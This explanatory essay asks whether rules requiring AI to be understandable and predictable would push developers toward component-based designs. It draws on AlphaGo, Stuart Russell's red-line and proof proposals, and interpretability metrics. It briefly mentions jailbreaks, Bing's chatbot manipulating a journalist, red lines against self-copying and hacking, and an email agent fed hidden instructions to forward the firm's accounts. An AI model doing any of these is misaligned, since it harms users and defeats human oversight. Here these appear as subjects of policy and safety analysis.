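# Requiring AI systems to be understandable and predictable, and whether this would favour component-based designs

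## How does building AI from components differ from training one large model?

For most of AI's history, engineers built systems by dividing a task into parts, working out how to do each part, and joining the parts together. Since the early 2010s, the dominant method has been to train a single large network on a very large amount of data, letting an automatic process determine how the network does the task. The resulting systems can do far more than the earlier ones, but people understand them far less.

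That trade-off is why building from components has come up again in discussions of regulation. Some researchers and campaigners want the law to require developers to build AI systems that they can understand, predict and control. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, favours such rules and expects them to push developers towards more predictable systems. Whether the rules would also push developers back to building from components is a further question, and answering it requires knowing what the two approaches involve.

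### Parameters and training

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output by passing numbers through layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a strength, called a weight, and the weights make up most of the network's parameters, the numbers that determine what it does with an input. Training sets these parameters automatically by repeating the same steps an enormous number of times. The network processes an example, and an algorithm measures how wrong the output was and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error.

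Engineers do not specify what the network learns during training. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, give the example of an image model whose first layers may come to detect edges and simple shapes, while deeper layers combine these into faces or objects.

A large language model, the kind of network behind ChatGPT, first learns to predict the next word of a text. Its developers then train it further on sample conversations and people's rankings of its answers. Stuart Russell told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that ChatGPT had 175 billion parameters at the time and was trained on several hundred billion words of text (*Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*). Large learned models are networks with billions of parameters or more whose behaviour comes from training rather than written rules.

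End-to-end training means training one network to turn raw input into final output, with no hand-designed stages in between. The older alternative is a pipeline, in which each stage passes its result to the next. According to *Limits of End-to-End Learning* (2017), one advantage of end-to-end training is that every learning step aims at the final goal, so engineers don't have to invent a separate training target for each module. It also spares them the slow work of deciding which features of the data the system should use. In practice, however, people still build such systems on top of existing features, according to *End-to-end Ensemble-based Feature Selection for Paralinguistics Tasks* (2022), a paper on the automatic analysis of speech.

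In a self-driving car built as a pipeline, one module might find the objects in the camera image and draw boxes around them, and a second might use the boxes to decide what the car does. An engineer can look at the boxes and see that the first module missed a cyclist. An end-to-end network has no such boxes, and *Development and testing of an image transformer for explainable autonomous driving systems* (2021) points out that this makes faults harder to diagnose. But the paper also says that modules trained separately may not serve the overall goal well, and that if engineers define the hand-over between modules badly, the whole system can perform poorly even when each module is good.

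### Russell's account of the older practice

Component-based design means building a system from separate parts, each with a stated function and a defined interface to the others. Russell describes it as the normal way of doing AI for most of the field's history: researchers broke intelligence down into its constituents, worked out each one in mathematical terms, and combined them. He compares the result to aeronautics, electronics and nuclear engineering. His examples run from the logical reasoning and planning systems of the 1960s to the rule-based expert systems of the 1980s, programs that applied long lists of "if this, then that" rules. (Those have not gone away. Russell notes that they live on in business software and commercial databases.)

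He then says that the behaviour of these systems was "by and large" predictable, and that researchers could usually tell in advance whether a design change would improve performance. Deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, changed that. He calls the trained networks black boxes, by which he means that anyone with access can inspect the internals, but they are largely impossible to understand. *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (Russell, 2023), given to a Senate forum that December, draws the same contrast in nearly the same words.

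Russell has worked in AI for more than forty years and was there for much of what he describes, but he offers no measurements or worked case, and "by and large" is a loose phrase. By his own account, deep learning brought roughly human-level speech recognition and machine translation, so the predictable systems were mostly doing easier or narrower tasks. Some of their predictability may have come from the narrowness of those tasks rather than from how people built the systems.

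Both approaches can involve learning, because an engineer can either write a component or train it. Russell mentions a draughts program by Arthur Samuel that learned to beat its creator in 1956. The clearest example of a trained component is a program for the board game Go.

### AlphaGo, a designed search with trained networks inside

A typical Go position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no computer can examine every continuation. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how Google DeepMind dealt with this problem in AlphaGo, the first program to beat a human professional at the full game without a handicap. AlphaGo's core is a tree search, a procedure that programmers designed step by step to explore possible future moves. The search uses two kinds of trained neural network.

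The policy network proposes moves. It takes the board as input and returns a probability for every legal move. The team trained it on about 30 million positions from games between strong human players, using the rule

Δσ ∝ ∂ log *p*σ(*a*|*s*) / ∂σ

Training changes the weights σ in whatever direction makes the human's move *a* in position *s* more probable. The best version of the network correctly predicted 57% of human moves in games it was not trained on.

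The value network evaluates positions. Here the team could specify exactly what the network should compute, namely the expected result of the game from position *s* if both sides play by a given policy *p*. The network only approximates that number. It learned to do this from another 30 million positions, each from a different game the program had played against itself.

The search ties these together by running the following cycle over and over:

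1. Starting from the current position, the program moves down the tree of continuations. At each step it takes the move with the highest *Q* + *u*. *Q* is the average evaluation of that move so far. The bonus *u* is proportional to *P* / (1 + *N*), where *P* is the policy network's probability for the move and *N* is the number of times the search has already tried it. Promising moves therefore get early attention, and the bonus fades as the visits mount up.
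2. When it reaches a position at the edge of the tree, it can add that position and call the policy network once, to get a *P* for each legal move there.
3. It evaluates the position in two ways: it asks the value network, and it plays the game out to the end at high speed with a much cruder policy. It then takes the average of the two.
4. It carries the result back up the tree and updates *Q* and *N* for every move on the path.

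When time runs out, the program plays the move that it has visited most often.

Because the parts are separate, Silver and colleagues could remove them one at a time and measure how much weaker the program became. The full single-machine program had an Elo rating of 2,890. On this scale, a side rated 230 points higher than its opponent wins about 79% of games. The program's rating fell to 2,416 without the value network, to 2,177 without the fast playouts, and to 2,077 when a simpler stand-in replaced the policy network. The policy network playing alone, with no search, had a rating of 1,517. So the trained networks and the designed search each account for a good deal of the program's strength.

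Russell calls AlphaGo a traditional game-playing system, which is fair because, like Deep Blue, the chess computer that played Garry Kasparov, it is a search program with a component for evaluating positions. Deep Blue's engineers wrote that component by hand, so its rules can be read. AlphaGo's team trained a value network to do the same job, and although its purpose is known, how it reaches its evaluations is opaque.

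AlphaGo also gives some reason to be careful with Russell's second claim, about foreseeing the effect of a design change, because it shows that a better component can make a worse system. The team improved a policy network through self-play, and the new version beat the original in more than 80% of their games, but the original worked better inside the search. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is "presumably" because humans consider a varied range of good moves while the self-play version concentrates on a single best one, though they seem to have found this explanation after the result. In another test, a larger and more accurate policy network won 69% of games against the standard one when each chose moves directly, but only 5% when each worked inside the search. This result is easier to foresee, because the larger network took 55 milliseconds per position instead of 5 and the search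 time was fixed. AlphaGo has learned parts, so it is not a clean test of what Russell says about older designs.

### A scale of designs

It is more useful, then, to place systems on a scale by how much of each one people designed and how much they left to training.

| Design | What people write | What training settles | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | Every rule | Nothing | 1980s expert systems |
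| Designed system with learned parts | The division into parts, the interfaces, and the procedure that combines them | How each learned part does its job | AlphaGo; a driving pipeline |
| Language model wrapped in software | The tools, filters and interface around the model | Most of what the system says and decides | ChatGPT; AI agents |
| Single end-to-end network | The network's structure and its training objective | Everything between input and output | One network from camera image to driving decision |

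Most of today's well-known products fall in the third row, which is awkward to classify. Bengio and colleagues distinguish the model from the system: GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. To build an AI agent, developers surround a model with "scaffolding", extra software that gives it a memory, a browser and other tools so that it can pursue a goal over many steps. Russell wrote in December 2023 that many labs were trying to build agents with language models as components.

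These systems are component-based on paper, but their parts differ in how clearly their functions are defined. A filter that blocks harmful text has a fairly definite job, and an engineer can test it on its own. The language model's job is something like "respond suitably to whatever comes in", which hardly specifies a function. Control also works differently than in AlphaGo, where written code chooses the final move using the networks' outputs. In a typical agent, the model's output determines the next step and the written code carries it out. Counting components would put the two designs in the same category, even though nearly all of the agent's behaviour comes from one component.

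Other designs fall between the rows. The 2021 driving paper proposes training the whole network end to end, but adding extra outputs partway through for people to inspect. An engineer chooses the function of each extra output and gives it its own training target.

Despite the name, the "experts" in a mixture-of-experts model have no stated functions. They are parallel sub-networks within some of the model's layers. To save computation, a small router selects only a few of them to run for each piece of text. Hunyuan-Large, a language model from the Chinese company Tencent, works this way and activates 52 billion parameters at a time. Nobody assigns the experts subjects such as law or chemistry. The developers train them and the router together, towards the same final objective, and any division of labour is a by-product. An engineer therefore has no stated function to check an expert against,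 and cannot expect to swap in a better expert, because the rest of the network has adapted to the existing one. A mixture-of-experts model belongs in the bottom row of the table, or in the row above once its developers wrap it in software.

### Understanding, specifying and arguing for safety

Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how a system produces its outputs, and also the research that aims at this understanding. AlphaGo's value network is hard to interpret, but its search is easy to interpret because a programmer can print the visit counts and averages and see why one move beat another.

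For a network like that, people often fall back on a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the network has given its output. For example, a map might highlight the stones that seemed to affect the value network's output most. Such an explanation may not match the real cause of the output.

A specification is a precise statement of what a system must or must not do. "Never play an illegal move" is a specification, and AlphaGo's search meets it by construction because its tree contains only legal moves. "Play well" is too vague to be a specification, as are most things people want from a chatbot.

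A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. The developer usually writes it, and Bengio and colleagues note that developers or regulators can then use it to decide whether to deploy the system. The evidence may come from examining how the system works internally, from a proof that it meets a specification, or just from many tests.

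## Who wants developers to be required to understand and predict their systems, and why?

Russell wants the law to require evidence that a system is safe before it goes on sale. One reason is that people know so little about what drives a large language model's output. Developers train these models to imitate what people write, and people write with goals, such as persuading a reader, winning an election or selling a product. In his July 2023 testimony, Russell argued that a model that imitates the writing may pick up something like the goals behind it, and that nobody can find out which ones. His example was a conversation between a New York Times journalist and an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 inside Microsoft's Bing search engine. For page after page, the model told the journalist that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Microsoft responded by limiting conversations to five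 prompts, which made such episodes less likely but did not explain them.

Russell expects AI systems to become more capable than people, and he thinks people could then lose control of systems whose goals they don't know. He considers human extinction a real possibility.

He also doubts that strong performance shows a system is reliable. His research group found that an average player could beat Go programs rated more than 1,000 points above the best human, just by playing in an unusual but legal style. Those programs are closely related to AlphaGo and use a search procedure that people designed, so including such a component does not guarantee that a system will behave predictably.

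### From the burden of proof to red lines

Russell's proposal starts from the principle that anyone who wants to sell a product must show that it meets stated safety criteria. This principle already applies to nuclear power, aviation, medicines and sandwiches. If a provider can't show this and so can't sell its product, Russell says "so be it". Fortune (2023) reported that in September 2023 he asked an audience whether they would board a plane that nobody had tested.

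The difficulty is writing the criteria. An aeroplane has a fairly obvious one, as Russell told Handelsblatt (2026): it shouldn't touch the ground unless somebody wants it to. A general-purpose AI system has so many uses that no legislature could list all the ways it might do harm. In 2023 Russell told the Senate that nobody knew how to write a criterion prohibiting exactly the systems that threaten humanity's existence.

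Russell therefore proposes starting with behavioural red lines, which are rules that forbid AI systems from ever doing specific, plainly unacceptable things. In 2023 his examples were copying itself, breaking into other computers, defaming real people and giving away classified information. By 2026 he had added impersonating humans and advising terrorists on building biological weapons. Major AI companies had made a voluntary commitment in July 2023 that listed several kinds of unacceptable behaviour, but Russell complained that the companies promised only to "give significant attention" to these behaviours.

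Under Russell's scheme, a system that did something prohibited would come off the market immediately, and the provider might pay a fine. Providers would also have to build in a way to shut down the system and any copies it had made. He wanted every copy of an open-source system to register itself and to contain code that lets a regulator switch it off.

He expects such rules to make developers "carry out further research on making AI systems predictable and controllable", which he calls an important side-effect in the December 2023 statement. He does not say there that developers would go back to building from components, and they could in principle do all of this research on a large learned model.

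How much pressure the rules would create depends on when they apply. In July 2023 Russell's red-line passage dealt mainly with withdrawing systems that had already misbehaved. Under that kind of rule, a company can release its product and hope it does not misbehave. That December he asked for proofs in advance. In January 2026 he spoke at a webinar of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which he heads. According to Stellar Moments' write-up of the session, *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026), he insisted on approval before release and did not accept fines after the harm as a substitute.

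But having to prove something in advance is not the same as having to understand it. Russell himself lists medicines as an example to follow, and regulators approve them largely on the results of clinical trials. Doctors have prescribed some drugs for decades without knowing how they work.

*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* (2025), an article on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that statistical testing is not enough for AI because people deliberately search for "jailbreaks", prompts that get round a model's safety training. On this argument, the developer has to answer for essentially every input, including those designed to trick the system. Drugs don't face this kind of attack, which makes the step from proof to understanding more plausible for AI. However, the argument applies better to misuse than to a system that misbehaves without provocation.

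### What would count as proof?

Russell uses "proof" to mean several different things. Sometimes he means the sort of evidence that regulators require for medicines and aeroplanes. Elsewhere he asks for "high confidence statements", and at the January 2026 webinar he suggested that the required confidence should depend on the harm. He said that a system that impersonates a human once a month might be tolerable, but that the limit for human extinction should be perhaps one chance in 100 million per year.

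In *AI: What If We Succeed?*, a talk to AI safety researchers, Russell (2024) also proposed requiring literal proof, using a technique from the 1990s called proof-carrying code. A program comes with a mathematical proof that it obeys some rule, and the computer checks the proof before running the program. Russell wants chips that refuse to run software without such a proof, because developers who ignore the law would still need chips. In an interview for *TI pioneer*, from Estonia's public broadcaster ERR, he added that nobody can stop the spread of models that anyone may download and strip of their safeguards, so the restriction has to be in the hardware.

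These versions would have very different effects. A developer might assemble a persuasive safety case for a large learned model out of tests, monitoring and partial knowledge of its workings, but none of that would pass a chip that checks mathematical proofs. If regulation did push developers towards components, it would probably be through the literal version, because it is easier to prove things about a system whose parts have precise specifications.

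Some people who are at least as worried as Russell think literal proof is the wrong thing to ask for. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence, answers "No." It argues that a proof about an AI system's behaviour rests on assumptions about the real world that may be wrong. This problem is most serious for attempts to prove that a superintelligent system will be good. Proving that a system won't cross a narrow red line is easier, but has the same problem. For example, a proof that a program cannot copy itself holds only if it accounts for every way copying could happen.

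Russell also acknowledges that meeting every red line would not show that a system is harmless, and he calls the red lines "necessary but not sufficient conditions for safety". In 2026, however, he told Handelsblatt that regulation is effective only if complying with it necessarily reduces the risk to an acceptable level. By that standard, his red lines are not effective regulation on their own, and much of the risk reduction would have to come from their side-effect, the research on predictability and control.

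He also said in July 2023 that nobody had the technical understanding to write a rule requiring developers to follow an accepted safe design, as happens with standard nuclear reactors. Methods existed for making a language model safer after its initial training, but he compared the results to reactors that leak continuously and explode frequently. So he proposed a performance standard, which sets the result and leaves the design to the developer, rather than a design standard, which prescribes how to build the product. Under Russell's scheme, the law would neither favour nor discourage component-based designs, and developers would adopt them only if they made it easier to meet the red lines.

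### Ruling out the easy way to comply

A company might comply with a red line without learning anything about its model. To stop a chatbot defaming people, for example, it could add a filter that blocks any accusation against a named person.

In the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025), Russell and eight other members of a Forum council ask for prohibitions that are clearly defined, obviously justified and the same everywhere. They add that complying with a red line must be difficult, "well beyond simple output filters", if the red line is to improve safety engineering.

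It is odd to want a safety rule to be hard to meet. If a simple filter reliably kept private information private, the public would have the protection the rule was meant to provide, and nobody would normally complain that the company had complied too easily. The condition makes sense if the rule is also meant to force better engineering, or if filters tend to fail against determined attackers and so don't solve the problem.

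The condition is also weaker than it first appears, because a company could satisfy it and still have a black box. The nine contributors offer system-wide monitoring, rigorous testing and enforceable accountability as safeguards that go beyond filters, but a company can apply all of these to a model that it doesn't understand. They call formal proof the gold standard for software but allow other approaches, and they suggest that regulators might ask for a safety case.

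There is some tension between the other conditions too. Self-replication is fairly easy to define, because it involves identifiable actions. Advice on weapons of mass destruction is among the gravest items on the Forum's list, but the contributors concede that it is hard to define, because what counts as effective advice depends on what the user intends and already knows. Countries also differ on what counts as defamation or discrimination. (The contributors say that they are not necessarily advocating any item on their list.)

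The OECD site's article offers a sensible method for these cases, in which regulators define what is clearly acceptable and what is clearly unacceptable, then narrow the grey area between them case by case. Its example is a ban on "power-seeking". An AI system might acquire more computing power just to finish a harmless task, so the regulator would need a more specific rule, such as a ban on actions that leave the system substantially more able to achieve goals in future. Even that rule would need considerable narrowing, since it might cover downloading a useful piece of software.

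### The giant birds

According to Russell, the companies object that they can't make high-confidence statements about the safety of their systems, so a law requiring such statements would stop them and China would take over the world. He replies that the companies chose a technology about which nobody can make such statements, and that this is their problem rather than the human race's.

In the 2024 talk he illustrated this with an invented history of aviation. Soon after the Wright brothers' flight in 1903, the industry loses interest in machines and starts breeding ever larger birds. Once the wingspans reach 150 or 200 feet, the birds can carry passengers, and nearly all the investment goes into breeding. The breeders ask the Federal Aviation Administration, the US aviation regulator, to certify a bird. The regulator points out that in all the tests the birds have eaten the passengers or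 dropped them in the ocean, and tells the breeders to come back when they can show the birds are safe. The breeders lobby Congress to get rid of the regulations instead.

Russell told the story again at the January 2026 webinar and drew a more pointed conclusion. Stellar Moments quotes him as suggesting that "training a giant black box with 10 trillion parameters" may not be a feasible way to build a system, because it doesn't support the guarantees that people require. His doubt is about guarantees, and it leaves open whether the black box would be useful or would usually behave well.

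The story is a good answer to an industry that treats its own choice of technology as unavoidable. But it persuades largely because listeners know that aeroplanes work. Nobody has yet built the equivalent in AI, a well-understood system that can do what a large language model does. Russell comes close to conceding this. Much of his research concerns machines that defer to people because they are uncertain what people want, and in 2024 he said that these were still some distance from replacing ChatGPT.

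He wants to build AI that is safe from the start, and dislikes the phrase "making AI safe" because it suggests that the system arrives like an alien spaceship and safety researchers then have to fix it. One approach, which he calls well-founded AI, is to build systems from parts that engineers understand, combined in ways they also understand, so that they can analyse the whole system as they would a power plant. (Cognitive Emulation, a proposal from the start-up Conjecture, has a similar aim.) Another of his ideas is a "formal oracle", an AI system whose only job is to choose the next valid step in a mathematical argument. It can use any search method, but it can only output true consequences of what people gave it.

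Here Russell favours something like component-based design, but he is describing research he would like to see, not predicting how companies would respond to a red-line law.

According to the article on the OECD's site, developers of today's language models probably cannot show that their systems won't cross a given red line, partly because the models are opaque. The other reason is that even if developers could analyse a model properly, they would probably find that it does cross the line, because it has learned from human behaviour, which is often unsafe. On this view, better interpretability might only confirm that the model is unsafe. Developers would then have to invest in "new architectures and methodologies", which could mean component-based designs or a different way of training a single network.

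The article also defends setting a standard before anyone knows how to meet it. A nuclear operator has to show an extremely low probability of failure even if it doesn't yet know how to design a plant that reliable. The required level of safety depends on what people need protection from, and a developer's inability to reach it is no reason to lower it. This argument is persuasive when the risk is extinction, but much less so when it is defamation, where a society might reasonably accept some errors in exchange for a useful product, as it does with newspapers.

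Its immediate purpose was to support the Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched on 22 September 2025. In that call, more than 200 prominent people and over 50 organisations urged governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026.

### Pauses, prohibitions and limits on computing power

Other campaigners share Russell's worry but would impose different duties. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which Russell signed. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. They complained that not even the developers could understand, predict or reliably control their systems. But they mainly asked for time for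 laboratories and outside experts to write shared safety protocols and for researchers to work on making existing systems more interpretable, among other things. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would not be training GPT-5, as Russell mentioned on a World Economic Forum podcast, but the laboratories never agreed to the general pause.

*A Narrow Path* (2024), a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, proposes that governments prohibit the development of superintelligence for 20 years and ban AI systems that improve other AI systems or can break out of the computing environment in which they run. Its proposal closest to Russell's is a ban on "unbounded" systems, those for which the developer can't justify in advance a claim about what the system will be unable to do. Developers would have to justify this kind of prediction before being allowed to build a system, whereas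 Russell's condition applies to release. Unlike a red line, which concerns what a system will do, the prediction concerns what it can do. A developer might be able to show that a small model can't design a weapon, yet have no idea why it answers a particular question as it does.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, wants to prevent artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people in every area. In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that AGI is not inevitable. He proposes that governments cap the computing power developers may use to train and run a system, make developers strictly liable for the most dangerous systems, and tighten safety requirements as the risk rises. A regulator could enforce the cap without understanding the model, by counting arithmetic operations.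 The cap could favour designs that do more with less computation, but those designs would not necessarily be easier to understand.

Liability would work more like Russell's red lines. At the January 2026 webinar, Russell argued that companies facing large claims would need insurance, and that insurers would demand safety procedures before selling it. He gave the example of early domestic electricity, when fires and electrocutions led insurers to set up Underwriters Laboratories, which still certifies products. Insurers want to predict losses, so liability would also give companies a financial reason to make their systems predictable. But it would not help with a disaster that leaves nobody to sue, which is why the OECD site's article says the worst cases must be prevented.

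Russell has at times joined demands that sound more like Aguirre's. When Handelsblatt asked him about a late-2025 letter calling for a halt to AGI development, he denied that the signatories wanted a ban. He said AGI should wait until there is a way to make it safe that convinces scientists and that the public broadly accepts. This would differ little from a ban for a company that can't meet the condition.

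### Amodei's case for disclosure

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, agrees with much of the diagnosis. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), he wrote that it was unacceptable for humanity to be ignorant of how such powerful systems work. He hoped for something like a brain scan for models, and said Anthropic aimed to have interpretability methods that can reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

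But Amodei thought the science of interpretability was too young for governments to require it. He preferred a law that makes companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to examine models before release. Companies could then learn from each other, and the public could see which were behaving responsibly. A stricter law would bind Amodei's own company, Anthropic, which is a reason for some caution about his view, though Anthropic has also put a lot of work into interpretability research.

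His argument is strong against a law that names particular methods. If a legislature had ordered every developer in 2025 to run that year's interpretability tests, companies might still be running them after researchers had found something better. The argument is weaker against Russell's proposal, which specifies a result but no method. Disclosure also has a weakness, because a company could truthfully report that it can't explain its model and then release it the next day.

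A harder objection for Russell to answer is that if no developer can give the required guarantee for a large learned model, a strict red-line law would take all such models off the market, along with whatever good they do. Russell accepts this consequence but argues that less would be lost than people think. He told Handelsblatt that many of the promised benefits don't require AGI, and pointed to the protein-folding models behind a 2024 Nobel Prize, which are specialised tools and have little to do with large language models. That is a fair point about biology, but people who use a language model every day to translate documents or write software would still lose it.

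### Positions in September 2026

Amodei has since moved towards stronger outside control. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he compared his plan to the safety car in Formula 1, which slows every driver without stopping the race. According to InternetUA's *Не сповільнювати, а сертифікувати* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the debate, he wants independent safety evaluators inside the companies, common standards, possibly backed by regulation, for leading developers in democratic countries, and an attempt to bring authoritarian states into a wider agreement. None of these measures would by itself require a developer to explain how its model works. Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft all supported the essay.

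Russell replied in the Guardian that the safety car is the wrong comparison. A new aircraft enters service only when it has passed its tests and been certified, even if that takes more than a year. He likened the alternative to Boeing releasing a new aircraft every year and hoping there would be time to finish the tests. In an interview for NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, he said that slowing down was like driving towards a cliff at 40 miles an hour instead of 60, and that he wanted "a barrier across the track".

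In the same interview, however, Russell said that Amodei recognises in his essay that such a barrier is needed, and that this is "really what he's asking for". This may be a generous reading. If Russell is right, the two men now agree that a developer should have to demonstrate certain safety properties before release, and Amodei has gone well beyond the disclosure rules he proposed in 2025. Russell also said he was disappointed that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, disagreed, and that President Trump regarded the whole story about AI risk as a hoax.

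## What would a regulator have to measure?

If a developer must show before release that its system is safe in some respect, someone has to decide what counts as adequate evidence. A system can be understandable, predictable or controllable without being the other two, so a regulator would need a test for each. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), an international standard, has separate clauses on controllability, explainability and predictability.

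Suppose a firm gives an agent built on a language model access to its staff's mailboxes, where it reads incoming messages and drafts and sends replies. The firm's one strict rule is that the agent must never send mail outside the firm. An input, *x*, is everything the agent is given, and *X* is the set of all possible inputs. The output, *f*(*x*), is what the agent then sends. The set of acceptable outputs, *S*, includes any message whose recipients all have addresses inside the firm, and also includes sending nothing.

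### Understanding

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers often called models interpretable without saying what they meant. He distinguished three senses in which people might understand how a model works.

A system is understandable in the strictest sense if a person can do every calculation behind an output in a reasonable time. The email agent is far from meeting this standard. A model with 175 billion parameters, the size Russell gave for ChatGPT, does roughly one multiplication per parameter for each word it writes. A person doing one multiplication a second would need about 5,500 years per word.

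"Understandable" can also mean that every input, parameter and calculation has an explanation in plain words. For example, one branch of a decision tree might cover all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. Nobody can explain each of the agent's billions of weights this way. Even a part that can be explained can mislead, though. In Lipton's example, a simple model of flu risk might give vaccination a positive or a negative weight, depending on whether the model also includes old age as an input.

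The last sense concerns the learning method. Mathematicians can prove that training a simple linear model will settle on a single solution, but they have no such proof for deep networks. Lipton says nobody can guarantee in advance that training a deep network will work on a new problem.

None of this automatically favours older designs. Lipton argues that unwieldy lists of rules and deep decision trees can be less transparent than a fairly compact neural network. An expert system with ten thousand rules might be impossible to take in as a whole, though a person could still follow the handful of rules behind one answer. (He also remarks that human beings don't meet any of the three standards.)

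A regulator could measure understandability and predictability in these senses by testing people. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) reports a test in which people answered multiple-choice questions about what a formula would output and how it would behave as one variable moved within a range. The score was the number of correct answers. Such a test is easy to run, but the score depends on who takes it. There is also no standard procedure, and Orgad, Barez and colleagues say in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) that interpretability research as a whole lacks agreed standards of success.

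For a model that fails all of these tests, a developer can offer a post-hoc explanation instead, and the regulator then has to measure its faithfulness. The simplest measure is how often the explanation leads to the right answer about the system:

faithfulness = Pr over *x* drawn from *D* of [*g*(*x*) = *f*(*x*)]

Here *g*(*x*) is the output that someone relying on the explanation would expect, and *D* is the distribution of inputs, meaning which inputs occur and how often.

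In the 1990s, Craven and Shavlik measured how closely decision trees could match neural networks in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. They trained small networks on four tasks and built a tree to imitate each one by feeding the network examples and recording its answers. Tree and network agreed on 95.9% of test cases for congressional voting records, but only 85.7% for a task about DNA. The trees had at most 15 branching points, so a person could read one fairly quickly, but someone using the DNA tree to predict the network's answers would be wrong in one case out of seven.

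A regulator would learn little about the email agent from even a very high score. If the explanation is "it writes only to colleagues" and the agent writes to an outsider once in 10,000 messages, the explanation is 99.99% faithful but wrong in every case the firm cares about. An explanation can also match a system's outputs without matching its reasons. Craven and Shavlik's method does not examine the inside of the network, so the tree could reach the same answers by a different route.

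The score also depends on *D*. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) gives the example of a program that recognises animals. An explanation of the program that ignores marsupials might be good enough in North America but not in Australia, so testers may have to measure faithfulness again in each new setting. The paper also proposes a way to check individual explanations. If the agent refuses to send a message "because the address is outside the firm", a tester can collect other messages with outside addresses and count how many the agent refuses to send.

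Other measures can conflict with each other. One keeps only the words the explanation cites and checks whether the model's output stays the same. Another deletes those words and checks whether the output changes. Suppose the agent treats a message as confidential if it contains either "merger" or "acquisition", and a message contains both. An explanation that cites only "merger" gets a perfect score on the first measure and the worst possible score on the second, because either word is enough by itself. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that these two measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Its test case is consumer credit in the United States, where a lender that rejects an applicant must state its principal reasons. A lender that picks its own measure therefore has some influence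 over which reasons count as accurate.

*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) gives a much more demanding definition, under which a system is interpretable to a person if that person's own reasoning reaches the system's result on every input. Checking this directly is infeasible even with only 100 yes-or-no inputs, which have about 10³⁰ combinations. A computer testing a billion a second would need about 40 trillion years. But if the output depends on only a few meaningful quantities, a tester only has to check the combinations of those.

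### Forecasting single outputs

A forecasting test can also work as an exam, in which someone says what the system will do with an input and the tester compares the forecast with what it does. Researchers use a two-stage version to find out whether an explanation helps. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), a predictor *P* sees an input *x*, the model's answer *y* and a changed input *x*′, and forecasts the answer to *x*′. It makes one forecast without the explanation *e* and one with it:

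without: *P*(*x*, *y*, *x*′)

with: *P*(*x*, *y*, *e*, *x*′)

An explanation's score is how much it improves the accuracy of people's predictions about the model. The score can be negative, because some explanations mislead (*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, 2026). A high score doesn't mean that the model behaves sensibly. *Self-CTRL* (2026) gives the example of a model that refuses a prompt if and only if the prompt contains the word "bomb". The policy is silly, but anyone who knows it can predict every refusal.

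Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, applied this kind of test to behaviour they found in real conversations. Google's Gemma-3-27B model, asked to explain an animation script, misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in 1 of 30. They built a test from many such experiments and gave another AI model three tools for reading the target model's internal activity, to see whether it could forecast which edits would matter. None of the tools improved its forecasts overall compared with reading the transcript alone. They sometimes helped, but at other times they misled the forecaster or missed the relevant fact. Similar tools have helped to uncover hidden behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into models, but having such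 tools would not be enough for a developer to pass a forecasting test.

Karvonen and colleagues admit that such forecasts are not useful in themselves, since anyone with access to the model can run the edited prompt. Most regulation wouldn't need them either. Anyone could forecast that AlphaGo's next move would be legal, even though few people could forecast the move itself. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defines predictability as how far people can anticipate key indicators, such as performance and safety, and treats this as often more sensible than forecasting everything a system does. It describes six self-driving systems that do equally well on average but differ in how easily people can tell where they will fail. The owner of a car that fails only in snow can leave it in the garage when it snows, which wouldn't help if the car failed at random.

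### Failure rates and guarantees

A regulator might therefore set a limit on how often a system does something unacceptable:

Pr over *x* drawn from *D* of [*f*(*x*) ∉ *S*] ≤ ε

In words, if inputs follow *D*, the chance of an output outside *S* is at most ε. If ε is one in a million and the email agent handles 10,000 messages a day, the firm should expect at most one violation every 100 days on average. Testers can estimate the rate by running the system on random samples from *D*, though confirming a very small ε takes a very large number of trials.

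The bound holds only for *D*. If *D* comes from last year's ordinary mail, the bound does not cover an outsider's message containing hidden instructions to forward the quarterly accounts.

A guarantee is stronger:

*f*(*x*) ∈ *S* for every *x* in *X*

There is no *D* here, so a message from an attacker counts as much as one from a colleague. Nobody can currently prove much of this kind about a large language model itself, although researchers have proved guarantees about small neural networks, including some for aircraft. But the firm can get a guarantee for the email agent quite easily.

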